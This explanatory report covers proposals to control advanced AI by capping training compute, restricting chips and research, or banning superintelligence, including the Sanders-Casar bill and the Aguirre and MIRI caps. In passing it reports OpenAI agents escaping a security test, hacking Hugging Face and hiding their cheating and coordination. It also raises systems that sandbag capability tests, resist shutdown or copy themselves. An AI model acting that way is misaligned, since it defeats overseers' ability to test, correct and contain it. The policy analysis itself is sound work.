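# Regulating Thought or Computation to Control Advanced AI

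## What does it mean to regulate thought or computation?

Proposals to regulate thought or computation aim to control advanced artificial intelligence (AI) before it exists. Most technology law deals with finished products and their use, but these proposals would limit how much computation a developer may use to build a system, who may hold the chips, which research people may do, or how capable any machine may become. Supporters fear that people could not correct a superintelligence, an AI that exceeds human performance across most domains, once it was built, so rules about its use would come too late. Critics usually reply that such limits are impractical, an objection that goes back at least to 1993, when the computers in question were far less powerful than a present-day phone.

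### What an AI system computes

Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to write to her landlord about a broken boiler. The chatbot runs on a model, which is mostly a very long list of numbers called weights. Software turns her request into numbers, combines them with the weights through multiplication and addition, and uses the result to choose a likely next word. It repeats the calculation for each word that follows. Running a finished model this way is called inference.

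Engineers count the work in FLOP, which are single arithmetic operations on decimal numbers. A common rule of thumb is that inference takes one multiplication and one addition, or two FLOP, per weight for each token (a word or piece of a word). A model with 100 billion weights therefore needs about 10¹⁴ FLOP to write a letter of 500 tokens. Nvidia's H100, an AI chip (a processor built for large-scale work of this kind), can do roughly 10¹⁵ FLOP per second at its peak. At that speed, the letter would take one chip about a tenth of a second.

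The weights got their values earlier, in training. The developer ran trillions of tokens of text through the model, had it predict each next token, and after every batch adjusted the weights slightly to make the correct tokens more likely. Calculating the adjustments takes about twice as much computation as making the predictions, so training takes about six FLOP per weight per token. With 100 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens, the total is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as the model would use to write sixty billion letters to landlords. At peak speed, this would take one chip about 190 years, or ten thousand chips about a week. In practice it would take somewhat longer, because chips rarely run at their peak.

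These numbers are only illustrative, but the imbalance is real and affects what a regulator could do. Producing one letter leaves almost no physical trace, while a large training run uses a hall full of expensive chips and a great deal of electricity for weeks. The run produces a file of weights that anyone with access can copy.

### Four things a law could limit

The most direct approach is to regulate capability, for example by forbidding any machine that outperforms people at some range of tasks. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015) surveys proposals for dealing with artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at or above human level across a wide variety of domains. It describes a "capped intelligence" scenario in which every AGI stays at roughly the human level. Capability would be hard to measure, because inspectors would have to test a machine after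 someone had built it, and nobody has settled the standard to test it against. The survey cites the AI researcher Ben Goertzel and a co-author, who say that no clear division separates AGI from narrower AI and that attempts to establish one have failed.

Computation is easier to quantify than thought. A compute cap forbids anyone to use more than a given amount, while a compute threshold sets the amount at which legal duties begin. A developer can work out the total before training starts, as in the boiler example, and an inspector who knows how many chips ran and for how long can at least bound it. But FLOP count the operations used in training, so two models with the same total can differ a good deal in what they can do.

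A law could instead regulate hardware by limiting who may make, buy, export or stockpile AI chips. Chips are physical objects with a factory and an owner, and the law can apply before anyone has decided what to compute.

Lastly, a research restriction would forbid people to carry out or publish specified kinds of work. It would apply earlier in AI development than the other kinds of regulation, covering even a new training method that exists only on a whiteboard. At that stage, inspectors may have nothing to examine except what is written there and the researchers themselves.

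Legislators can combine these targets, and they often use one as a proxy for another. Someone who worries about capability may well limit computation instead, because inspectors can measure it.

### Three senses of "regulating thought"

Critics sometimes call all such laws the regulation of thought. The phrase has at least three meanings, and an argument that works for one may not work for the others.

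Regulating thought or computation can mean limiting what machines may compute. If some computation amounts to thinking, a compute cap limits thinking by machines. That premise has some support. The mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge reported in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that participants at a 1992 workshop generally agreed that minds can exist in something other than biological matter. A cap would constrain companies with data centres, but the people in those companies would be as free to think as before.

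Regulating thought or computation can also mean limiting what researchers may investigate. Such laws restrict human inquiry, so the comparison with censorship is much more plausible here.

The remaining sense concerns human thinking that relies on devices. Vinge called the partnership of person and computer "intelligence amplification", and thought in 1993 that a human with a doctorate and a good workstation could probably get top marks on any written intelligence test. People now routinely draft, calculate and remember with machines. A rule against training a very large model would not affect the tenant's own reasoning, but one that limited the power of her laptop, or made it report what she ran on it, would come much closer to regulating her thinking. Legal protections for thought might then apply.

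### The early argument, 1993 to 2015

Vinge expected machines of greater than human intelligence to arrive between 2005 and 2030. He called the event the Singularity because he thought existing models of the future would fail beyond it. He dismissed prohibition, arguing that work would continue even if every government understood the threat and was in "deadly fear" of it. He reasoned that each advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so forbidding such advances "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

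That reasoning assumes that the someone else has the means, a premise Vinge did not defend. It fits a little awkwardly with the rest of his paper. He based his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, and when he imagined a world without a Singularity, it was one where hardware performance levelled off and nothing ever "woke up". He presented the stall as a possible failure of engineering and did not consider that a government might cause one on purpose.

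Bill Joy, a co-founder of Sun Microsystems, took the opposite view in *Wired* magazine in 2000. He worried about genetics, nanotechnology and robotics, the last of which included intelligent machines that he thought feasible by 2030. Nuclear weapons had required rare materials and large plants, but he argued that these newer technologies would require neither, so small groups could use them for "knowledge-enabled mass destruction". Since that left only knowledge to control, he proposed "relinquishment", by "limiting our pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge". His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons and the later treaties on biological and chemical weapons. He acknowledged that verification would need a regime of unprecedented scale and would strain personal privacy and commercial secrecy.

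In *Promise + Peril*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil (2000) replied that the dangers were real (he had helped to bring them to Joy's notice) but that Joy's prescription was too broad. He argued that nanotechnology results from a general trend towards miniaturisation and that many separate groups pursue it for different ends, so there is no central project to close down. Giving up the whole field would, he thought, be economic suicide for any company or nation. Work would continue underground, where the least responsible people would have a monopoly on the expertise, and patients waiting for cures would suffer.

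Kurzweil did accept some limits, however, which put him closer to Joy than the exchange might suggest. He said they disagreed about "granularity". He endorsed "fine-grained" relinquishment, such as a professional rule against building things that can copy themselves in the natural environment, or a design in which self-copying devices must fetch their instructions from a secure central server. He also wanted regulatory bodies and computer-assisted surveillance by the police. His reply is therefore a much stronger argument against banning entire fields than against narrower bans.

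Anthony Berglas (2008), in the self-published paper *Artificial Intelligence Will Kill Our Grandchildren (Singularity)*, proposed regulating computers rather than knowledge. He wanted to limit the production of ever more powerful computers and so "starve any AI of processing power". He thought this was urgent because of a rough calculation. Desktop computers could recognise speech almost as well as people, and people seemed to use well over 0.01% of the brain's volume for that task. He concluded that a machine ten thousand times as fast as a desktop should match the whole brain, and that engineers could build one very soon.

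Berglas also held that hardware rarely limited AI research in his day, and that the obstacle was that nobody knew how to write the software. He estimated that the genetic difference between humans and chimpanzees that bears on intelligence might be as little as 0.01 megabytes of data, which suggested to him that a few clever insights might suddenly solve the problem. This makes his plan look urgent but also fragile, because if existing computers were already nearly sufficient, a halt to new ones would leave the danger in place. Sotala and Yampolskiy report that he was prepared to destroy existing processors as well, in the hope of a delay of decades or centuries. They add in a footnote, without giving his reasons, that he no longer believes anyone can effectively restrict hardware or otherwise prevent AGI.

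Sotala and Yampolskiy discussed all these ideas under the heading of relinquishment. They considered the precedents that the writer Bill McKibben had offered for outlawing AGI, including China's renunciation of seafaring in the 1400s, Japan's of firearms in the 1600s, and the West's retreat from the pesticide DDT. They found these unconvincing because Japan fought in the Second World War, China now has a navy, and DDT had reasonable substitutes, which AGI probably does not. They also cited the sociologist James Hughes, who objected that a ban would only move the work to other countries. They discussed Berglas's plan to restrict hardware alongside an observation by the essayist Gwern Branwen that progress in chips depends on a small number of expensive, centralised factories, which are easy targets for regulation and which nobody could develop in secret.

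They did not consider relinquishment "a viable class of proposals", and that judgment covered everything under the heading. They wrote that no society had ever relinquished a general, multi-use technology like AGI for good, and they saw no theoretical reason to expect this to change.

"For good" is a demanding test. Japan's retreat from firearms fails it, and so would a limit on AI that held for fifty years, which is about the least Berglas hoped to gain. The verdict also doesn't address Branwen's point about factories, because it rests on historical precedent and has little to do with how people make chips. The same authors were "generally supportive" of regulating AGI research because they thought an arms race would be one of the worst possible outcomes. They noted that advanced research tends to need major investments, which even modest surveillance might detect.

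### What changed after about 2020

When these authors wrote, hardware seemed plentiful. Sotala and Yampolskiy quoted estimates of the human brain's computing capacity ranging from 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁷ operations per second, while the fastest supercomputer of November 2012 managed 10¹⁶ FLOP per second. They pointed out that the two units do not convert neatly, but on those figures the world already had about enough computing power and lacked the right program, so a limit on hardware would have come too late.

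Around 2020, researchers found that language models improve in a fairly regular way as developers add weights, text and computation together. The leading developers therefore trained their strongest models on thousands of specialised chips at a time, then on tens of thousands. The largest sites now hold well over a hundred thousand. Only a few companies can design these chips, and even fewer can manufacture them.

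That reopened a question many people had thought settled. Joy had wanted to limit knowledge because the technologies he feared needed no large facilities, but frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models at any given time) do need them. Vinge's "someone else" still has every reason to go ahead when others hold back, but now has to obtain the chips. Branwen's remark about factories, an aside in a debate about software, became the starting point for much of the policy that followed.

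All of this describes how developers build frontier models now. A cleverer method might need much less hardware, and some guesses are very low. *Is it possible to prevent AGI*, an undated forum post, cites the AI researcher Steve Byrnes for the view that AGI could probably run on one high-end consumer graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing writer on AI risk, for the view that it could probably run on a home computer from 1995. The post concludes that a limit might have to go as low as the home computers of about 1985 to be safe. Nobody can check these figures, because nobody has such a program. They also concern running a system, while the great expense now is in training one. But if they are even roughly right, controlling the big data centres would only delay AGI unless enforcement also covered computers in people's homes.

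### The charge of impracticality

This report examines the claim that limits on computation, hardware, research or machine intelligence are impractical. The writers discussed above used this claim to make several different objections.

Goertzel and Hughes both objected that nobody can say where the prohibited work begins. This is a serious problem for a ban on AGI or on "dangerous" research, but hardly one for a numerical cap. Another objection is that violators could hide, which is easier if they need only a whiteboard than if they need a hall full of chips. Vinge objected that a country that restrains itself loses to one that does not, a problem that only an agreement among governments would solve. Berglas's own paper raises the concern that better methods will make any fixed limit on hardware obsolete.

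Even a limit that works would have drawbacks. Kurzweil thought a society would forgo cures and growth. The Kurzweil Library's *Statement for Extropy Institute Vital Progress Summit* adds that it would also lose defences, arguing that people contained software viruses only because knowledge of them was widely available. A reply to Joy in MIT Technology Review's *Not By Reason Alone* (2000) questioned whether human reasoning can foresee the effects of research at all. If it can't, nobody could choose sensibly what to give up.

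Limits can also reduce freedom, and critics have sometimes combined this objection with the prediction that the limits will fail. According to the Kurzweil Library's statement, stopping these technologies is not feasible "without adopting a totalitarian system". Another reply to Joy, *Embrace, Don't Relinquish, the Future*, separates the two objections. It argues that relinquishment without coercion is a utopian fantasy, because billions of people will not go along with it, and that coercive enforcement would turn the fantasy into a "frightening dystopia". Only the second objection assumes that someone can enforce the limit. How much freedom would be lost depends on where the limit is set. A ceiling low enough to cover a home computer would require inspectors to look inside home computers, while a cap that binds only the owners of ten thousand AI chips might not.

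## Can a law forbid machines above a certain level of intelligence?

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have drafted a law of this kind, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. They announced it on 3 September 2026 and introduced it in the United States Congress on 23 September. Some reports, such as MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), give 3 September as the date of introduction. But the sponsors called the bill "forthcoming" that day in the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) noted that they had not yet released the full text. The dates matter because the sponsors described the machines they wanted to forbid differently each time.

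### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

The Sanders-Casar bill would permanently forbid anyone to develop or deploy artificial superintelligence, according to the sponsors' release on its introduction, which Orlando Advocate ran as *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. It would also pause "advanced AI" development until a new cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence was running and had set safety rules and a process for reviewing models. Developers would then need federal approval to deploy advanced systems, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). The department would monitor frontier models throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as subverting a shutdown command, and the destruction of any superintelligence.

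People who broke or tried to evade these rules could go to prison for up to 20 years, a penalty the sponsors compare to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. A company could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty, which would force it to dissolve and stop doing business for good. Democrats won both chambers of Congress in November, but Wiblin points out in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that any such bill would still have to survive a presidential veto.

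The reach of such a law depends on how it defines superintelligence. In the summary released with their September announcement of *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar included any system whose capabilities "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", as well as systems that someone could "easily" modify to reach that level. By the time the bill was introduced, its sponsors were describing an AI that "exceeds human cognitive performance and capabilities across most domains", and they no longer mentioned easy modification.

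A ban on machines that match people would forbid AGI and arguably some products already on sale, since current chatbots do as well as many people at a broad range of written tasks. A ban on machines that exceed people in most domains would allow those products, and even the "capped intelligence" scenario that Sotala and Yampolskiy described, in which machines stop at roughly the human level. Companies that now sell AI systems could perhaps accept this later wording, but the earlier ban on matching people might have put them out of business.

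Both versions also cover any system capable of disempowering humanity, for instance by overthrowing the US government. This is a test of danger, which a system could meet without being especially intelligent in general. A program that only designed viruses might qualify. Whether a system qualifies would also depend on the world's defences, so it could become illegal, or stop being illegal, without anyone altering it.

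The word "superintelligence" has become less useful in Washington. Six days after the bill's introduction, President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence". Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that the term now covers everything under the existing statutory definition of AI, which includes machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. That definition would include spam filters. The order doesn't change statutes, and the bill has its own definition, so the two would not conflict in court. But the order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump's safety accord says it's 'super intelligence', not AI*, so Congress could end up considering two incompatible definitions.

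### A ban with conditions

The bill has a less formal predecessor, the Statement on Superintelligence. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, published it in October 2025. The statement's signatories included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, whose research underlies much of present-day AI. The signatories called for a ban that would last until there was "broad scientific consensus" that people could build superintelligence safely and keep it under control, and until the public strongly supported building it. Sanders quoted the passage in a draft bill in March 2026 (Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, 2026).

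A permanent ban has no such provision for lifting it. Its sponsors could answer that a later Congress can repeal any statute, but the Statement also specifies what evidence should change people's minds and puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to build the machine.

The conditions are loose, as one would expect from a short public appeal. The appeal names no body to decide when a consensus is broad enough, and a determined minority of scientists might be able to prevent one indefinitely. Opinion polls could measure public support, though someone would have to choose the question. The safety condition is also harder to meet than it looks, because scientists would have to agree that people could control a kind of system nobody has built, based on theory and on weaker systems that may behave differently. Supporters would probably reply that if scientists cannot agree on this, that is a good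 reason not to build such a system.

### Measuring a machine against people

A law that compares machines with human performance has to specify which humans. The chatbot that helps the tenant complain about her boiler may write a better letter than she would but a worse one than a housing lawyer. The sponsors' release does not specify whether the comparison is with an average person, an expert or the best person in each field. "Most domains" is also unclear, because the number of domains depends on who draws up the list. Mathematics could count as one domain or thirty, and that choice could determine whether the law covers a system that is brilliant at mathematics but poor at running a shop.

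If a regulator settled all that, ARC-AGI-3 would be a natural test to choose. Its small, game-like puzzles come without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), published in September by the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, reports that OpenAI's leading model scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in the other.

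The difference came from the harness, the software that connects a model to a task. A harness shows the model what is on the screen, passes its moves back to the game, and controls how much of the earlier play the model can still consult. The foundation got the lower score with its Standard harness, which it uses for comparisons because that harness works the same way for every company's models. It got the higher score with a harness that had features OpenAI had designed to manage the model's working record of the game. OpenAI said Astra had saturated the test. The foundation said it was not claiming Astra was AGI.

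Both scores are valid. The Standard harness is fairer for comparing companies, while the other better shows what a customer with good software could get from the model. A regulator worried about danger should therefore use the higher score, and the sponsors' earlier definition would have supported this, because changing the harness is an easy modification. But if "an AI" means the model without such help, the lower score is the relevant one. The statute would have to specify which score counts, since on this test that determines whether the system has matched people or fallen well short.

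If the law said "exceed" instead of "match", a regulator would also need a way to measure performance above the human level. People can solve every puzzle in ARC-AGI-3, so a machine that solves them all has only matched people. To show that it exceeds them, a regulator could compare speed or the number of moves, or set problems that people cannot solve. People can check answers they could not have found in some fields, such as mathematics, but in others, such as business strategy or diplomacy, examiners may struggle to recognise an answer better than their own.

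The bill would also change developers' incentives. OpenAI gained from reporting 99.9%, but under the bill a high score could be evidence of a crime, so developers would have reason to submit the simplest harness they could defend. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi has the same worry about a milder proposal and doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that an unwilling company would find hard to game. The systems may not cooperate either, so an examiner testing whether a system is too capable can't assume that it is doing its best. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke out of a security test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. As Axios recounts, the models tried to hide their cheating and their coordination.

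A capability limit can still be meaningful despite these problems. Courts apply standards such as "reasonable care" and "unfit to drive" without a number, and people with a lot to lose usually stay well within a limit that is unclear. Some cases would also be easy. If a machine outperformed the best specialists in nearly every field tested, few people would argue about the harness. The hard cases are in the range just below that, where developers are working now. A criminal statute that is unclear about what it forbids is also open to a constitutional challenge for vagueness.

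### Finding out too late

A model can't be tested until it exists. Before training begins, a developer can forecast fairly well how accurately a model will predict the next word, but forecasts of particular abilities are much less reliable. When the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%. Six months later, Astra reached 62.7% on the Standard harness. A regulator would have had little reason to expect that from the March result. A better harness can also raise a model's score after training has finished.

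If testing the finished model is the only way to prove it illegal, a ban meant to prevent superintelligence from existing can be broken before anyone detects the offence. The bill's provision for supervised destruction seems to anticipate this. Destruction would work on weights that stayed where the developer put them, but it might fail against a system that could copy itself elsewhere or resist being shut down, which is the kind of system the sponsors worry about.

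Several measures would reduce the problem. Developers save intermediate versions of a model during training, so inspectors could test those and stop the run when scores approached the limit. Legislators could set the limit well below the level they fear, though this would also forbid some harmless and useful systems. The bill's penalties also apply to attempts, so prosecutors wouldn't have to wait until someone had built a forbidden system. If a company had told investors it was building superintelligence, those statements would provide much of the evidence, but it would be harder to convict if it had described the same work as building a better assistant.

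The temporary pause avoids the delay more directly, because it stops development without anyone having to show that a particular model is too intelligent. But it still needs a definition of which AI counts as advanced, and the sponsors' release does not include one.

Critics of slower, model-by-model regulation also doubt that tests can reveal danger in time. Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which studies the course of AI development, argue that this approach is doomed because neither scientists nor regulators know how to determine a model's potential dangers reliably. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports their fear that companies would carry on dangerously "with a stamp of approval". They are criticising a licensing scheme, but regulators would need much the same knowledge to decide which machines an intelligence limit covers.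 Their argument therefore favours stopping a whole category of development over judging each model.

### What Rice's theorem rules out

If testing comes too late, an inspector could try to work out from a system's code what it will do, but there is a mathematical limit to this. Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1953 that no general procedure can decide correctly for every program, from its code, whether its behaviour has a given property, unless all programs have that property or none do.

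For example, suppose a checker could always determine correctly whether a program will ever send an email. Given any program Q that sends no email, we can write a new program that runs Q and sends an email when Q finishes. The new program sends an email only if Q finishes, so the checker could be used to determine whether any such Q finishes or runs forever. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do this for every program, so the checker cannot exist. The same argument rules out a checker that always determines whether a program will ever carry out a cyberattack.

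The theorem applies only to a single procedure that must be right about every possible program, so it doesn't show that no regulator could ever identify a dangerous AI. An inspector has to judge particular systems, and people often prove things about particular programs. For example, anyone can see that a program that only prints "hello" will never attack a power station.

The theorem also assumes programs that may run without limit. When a language model calculates its next word, it performs a fixed number of operations and always finishes, so in principle an inspector could try every input and check the results. But with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁵⁰ possible prompts of only ten tokens each, far too many for any computer to try. Exhaustive testing is therefore impractical even where the theorem doesn't apply. A model that acts for days with its own notes and internet access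 is closer to the open-ended programs Rice had in mind.

Regulators can also confirm that a program does something more easily than they can confirm that it never will. If a program does send an email, someone who runs it for long enough on the right input will see it happen, but not having seen an email so far is much weaker evidence that the program will never send one. Capability tests have the same weakness, because a success shows that a system can do something, while a failure may only mean that the examiner used the wrong prompt or harness.

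A law could put the burden of proof on developers, with a regulator approving only systems they had shown to be safe. Rice's theorem does not prevent such a rule, because the regulator would not need a procedure that sorts all programs correctly and could refuse some safe systems that lacked proof. The rule's severity would depend on the standard of proof. Nobody can yet prove mathematically that a frontier model lacks a dangerous ability, so requiring that kind of proof would amount to a complete ban. If regulators accepted evidence from tests and inspections instead, they would have to judge how much was enough and would face the measurement problems again.

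### Limiting the process instead

Legislators could also regulate how developers build AI without limiting how intelligent it may be. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, outlined a law partly along these lines in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November 2026. He thinks a pause is infeasible and undesirable. His proposal has five elements: risk assessments, compulsory testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a rule for pacing the frontier.

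Recursive self-improvement means AI systems building more capable AI systems. Developers already use AI for part of this work. OpenAI's researchers used GPT-5.3-Codex to monitor and debug its own training run, according to a company statement quoted in Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*. Amodei would allow AI to assist in this way but wants to prevent the full version, in which an AI builds its successor without human involvement. Anthropic had warned in *When AI builds itself* that the full version might increase the risk of people losing control.

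His speed limit would be a waiting period, as Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* explains. For an initial 60 to 90 days, a developer could not use a much more capable new model to advance the next frontier models, except for safety work, and a qualified agency could extend the wait. Human researchers would have that time to study the new model before it helped develop its successor. Anthropic is testing a 14-day wait on its own models after training ends, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026).

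Much of this is easier to check than intelligence. An inspector would ask when training ended, when staff first used the model for research on its successor, and what they used it for. The inspector could learn much of that from dates and computer logs, and evaluators inside the company could look for gaps if they had real access. thezvi argues that the laboratories have not fully given evaluators the employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

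The waiting period still requires some measurement, because someone must decide when a new model is "much more capable". A developer could try to avoid the wait by improving its models in many small steps, but a regulator could address this by comparing each model with the last one that went through the full waiting period. The exemption for safety work is harder to enforce, because a method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably usually makes it more useful for other research too.

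If each model helps build the next, a wait of 60 to 90 days would allow at most four to six generations a year, and fewer once training time is added. According to a February 2026 account in Hyperdimensional, new models were already arriving every three to four months, and would arrive every one to two months in its conservative scenario for automated research. On those figures, the rule would do little to slow the present pace but would restrain the acceleration that many people expect. Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, told TechCrunch that the proposed waits were "too fast" and that nothing in the outline would stop progress from speeding up dramatically. The second claim is a little too strong, because the waiting period alone would limit acceleration somewhat, especially if an agency can extend it. But he is right that the rule would leave room for considerable acceleration,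 and it sets no upper limit on the intelligence machines may eventually reach.

Casar responded to the essay by saying that Congress must ban AI too powerful for people to control. He has said his own bill would immediately halt AI's ability to develop new AI in place of humans. He and Amodei are therefore worried about the same process, but they disagree about whether developers should stop or wait.

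Diario TI reports that Amodei prefers a rule based on capability to a cap on computation for pacing the frontier. An agency would set thresholds of capability, and regulators could block the training or deployment of any model that passed one without matching improvements in safety. Amodei doesn't propose values for the thresholds. The rule is more flexible than a permanent ban, because a developer could cross a threshold if it improved its safeguards, but the agency would face the same disputes about harnesses and comparisons with people. It would also have to measure safety, which is probably harder than measuring capability.

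### Why proposals turn to proxies

Such proposals have gradually shifted from limiting intelligence towards limiting things that are easier to observe. In March 2023 an open letter asked laboratories for a verifiable pause of at least six months in training systems "more powerful than GPT-4". GPT-4 was a real system, so the comparison was less abstract than one with human beings. But nobody can test how powerful a system is before training it, so the natural way to apply the request was to look at the size of the planned training run.

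Sanders went further in the draft of March 2026. He cited both the open letter and the Statement on Superintelligence in its findings, but the rule he proposed was a moratorium on building new AI data centres. Officials could enforce it without any theory of intelligence, by defining an AI data centre and then looking for construction sites.

Nobody can measure a model's intelligence before training starts, and a developer can dispute any measurement made afterwards. Many proposals therefore use computation as a proxy, even though a limit on computation may stop a large but harmless model and miss a smaller, dangerous one.

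## How would a limit on computation work?

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose one of the strictest limits on computation in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They would rather limit what a system can do, but they settled for computation because it is relatively easy to define and measure.

Training a frontier model takes a large amount of computation, which runs on physical equipment. Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, observes in *How to not build AGI*, from *Keep the Future Human* (2025), that hardware, unlike software, costs a lot to copy and is hard to move across borders. Heim and Koessler point out in *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) that a cloud company can confirm how much computation a customer has used without seeing the model or its data.

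### Counting a training run

The usual estimate of the computation used in training is C = 6ND, where C is the total FLOP, N is the number of weights (also called parameters), and D is the number of tokens in the training text. The 6 is the figure from the boiler example.

Training a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP (6 × 7 × 10¹⁰ parameters × 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens). If each chip does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, which is about 40% of an H100's peak, 10,000 chips would finish in about 18 days, while 16 chips would need about 31 years.

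A cap can spare small users without a special exemption, because they can't reach it in a useful time. One chip running continuously for a year performs about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, so its owner would need almost 80 years to reach a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. The owner could still download a model that somebody else had trained, run it, and modify it a little. The effect on small users depends on the cap's level, and the proposed levels differ by a factor of a thousand.

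### Aguirre's two caps

Aguirre would cap the computation used to produce any output of an AI model, including the model's training, at 10²⁷ FLOP. Training would normally account for nearly all of it. The 70-billion-parameter model would use less than 1% of this limit. No system had reached the limit when he wrote, and 100,000 chips running at the speed above would take more than nine months to reach it.

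He would also cap the speed at which an AI system runs, at 10²⁰ FLOP per second. Of the proposals, this comes closest to limiting how fast a machine may think. It is meant to stop a finished model from running very fast, or as thousands of cooperating copies, which a cap on total computation does little to prevent. The limit is generous, equal to about 100,000 H100 chips at their peak and roughly a thousand times the highest estimate of the human brain's capacity that Sotala and Yampolskiy quoted. The chatbot that wrote to the landlord could write a million such letters every second without exceeding it.

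The caps need rules for what to count. In Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes*, Aguirre counts every computation that could have changed the output had its own result been different. That includes preparing the data, training, fine-tuning (further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples), and training any other model whose outputs were used as training material. The count stops wherever a human has significantly changed the material, and it excludes discarded trial models. By the same logic, AI agents that exchange messages would count together against the speed cap, since each affects what the others produce.

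This is thorough, but it would be hard to apply strictly. If the tenant posts her chatbot's letter on a housing forum and another developer later collects the forum's text, all the computation used to train the chatbot would count toward the new model's total. Much of the internet now contains text written by chatbots. A regulator would have to ignore small contributions and decide what counts as small.

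Aguirre suggests starting in the United States, where the government would ask companies to stop any run that might exceed the cap. Within about a year, developers would register runs above 10²⁵ FLOP, and manufacturers would build controls into their chips. Any tightly linked cluster capable of 10¹⁸ FLOP per second would then need regular permission from a remote "governor" to keep computing. An international agency with the power to raise or lower the caps would follow. Aguirre estimates that about a thousand H100s, or about a hundred of Nvidia's newer B200s, would reach 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. He lists as a drawback that a fixed speed limit would cover smaller and smaller installations as chips get faster.

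He wants the caps to stop a runaway to superintelligence. He doesn't claim that they would prevent AGI, which he would regulate through strict legal liability, licensing and safety standards. He thinks a cap will probably allow systems powerful enough to disrupt society unless it is quite low.

### The MIRI draft agreement

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that regards superintelligence as likely to cause human extinction. Their draft treaty, which the United States and China would lead, would forbid any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP. Training the 70-billion-parameter model would take about six times that much computation. With the same 15 trillion tokens, a developer could train a model of at most 11 billion parameters.

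Training runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP would be legal under supervision. The developer would report the run in advance and disclose its code, data and estimated total FLOP. American and Chinese inspectors on site would both have to approve the run in writing, and it could use only techniques on an approved list. If the model began to show worrying abilities, the treaty's technical body could order a pause. Runs below 10²² FLOP would need no approval.

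A separate rule covers models that already exist. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025. Many have open weights, which anyone can download and run, so nobody can recall them. The draft lets people keep using these models but forbids training them further with more than 10²³ FLOP.

The hardware rule is meant to make the training limits enforceable. Any cluster with more computing capacity or memory than 16 H100s would have to be in a facility declared to the technical body, and governments would have 120 days to find and register all such clusters. Owners couldn't avoid this rule by dividing a cluster on paper, because chips would count together if they shared a site, had a fast enough connection, or worked on the same job. The body would track new chips from the factory onwards. Chip use at declared facilities would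 be checked continuously, and operators would have to switch the chips off if the checks could not rule out forbidden training.

A threshold of 16 chips would let the owner of an undeclared cluster reach the supervised band but make it impractical to reach the forbidden one. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips reach 10²² FLOP in 18 days and 10²⁴ in about five years. Scher and colleagues estimate 7.3 days and two years, because they assume that the chips use less precise numbers, which roughly doubles their speed, and spend more of their time on useful work. On either estimate, the forbidden band is impractical to reach. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025, so few individuals own that many. Scher and colleagues would have preferred a lower threshold for some purposes, but they expect small clusters to be hard to find.

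The training cap of 10²⁴ FLOP has a less exact basis. They chose it because they don't expect models of that size to be dangerous with the methods of 2025, and because it leaves some margin for better methods. Some developers had already exceeded it. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model released in late 2024, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. They compare this with the Washington Naval Treaty of 1922, which made governments scrap warships they already had. They describe their numbers as best guesses that need further study. The technical body could change a threshold immediately for 30 days if delay would be dangerous, and could allow larger runs for purposes such as medical technology or self-driving cars.

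The gap between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ mostly comes from a difference in aims. Aguirre wants to stop the last step to superintelligence and manage what comes before it. Scher and colleagues want to stop earlier, before AI can automate AI research, and they don't trust anyone to recognise the last step in time.

### The Compute Pause Button

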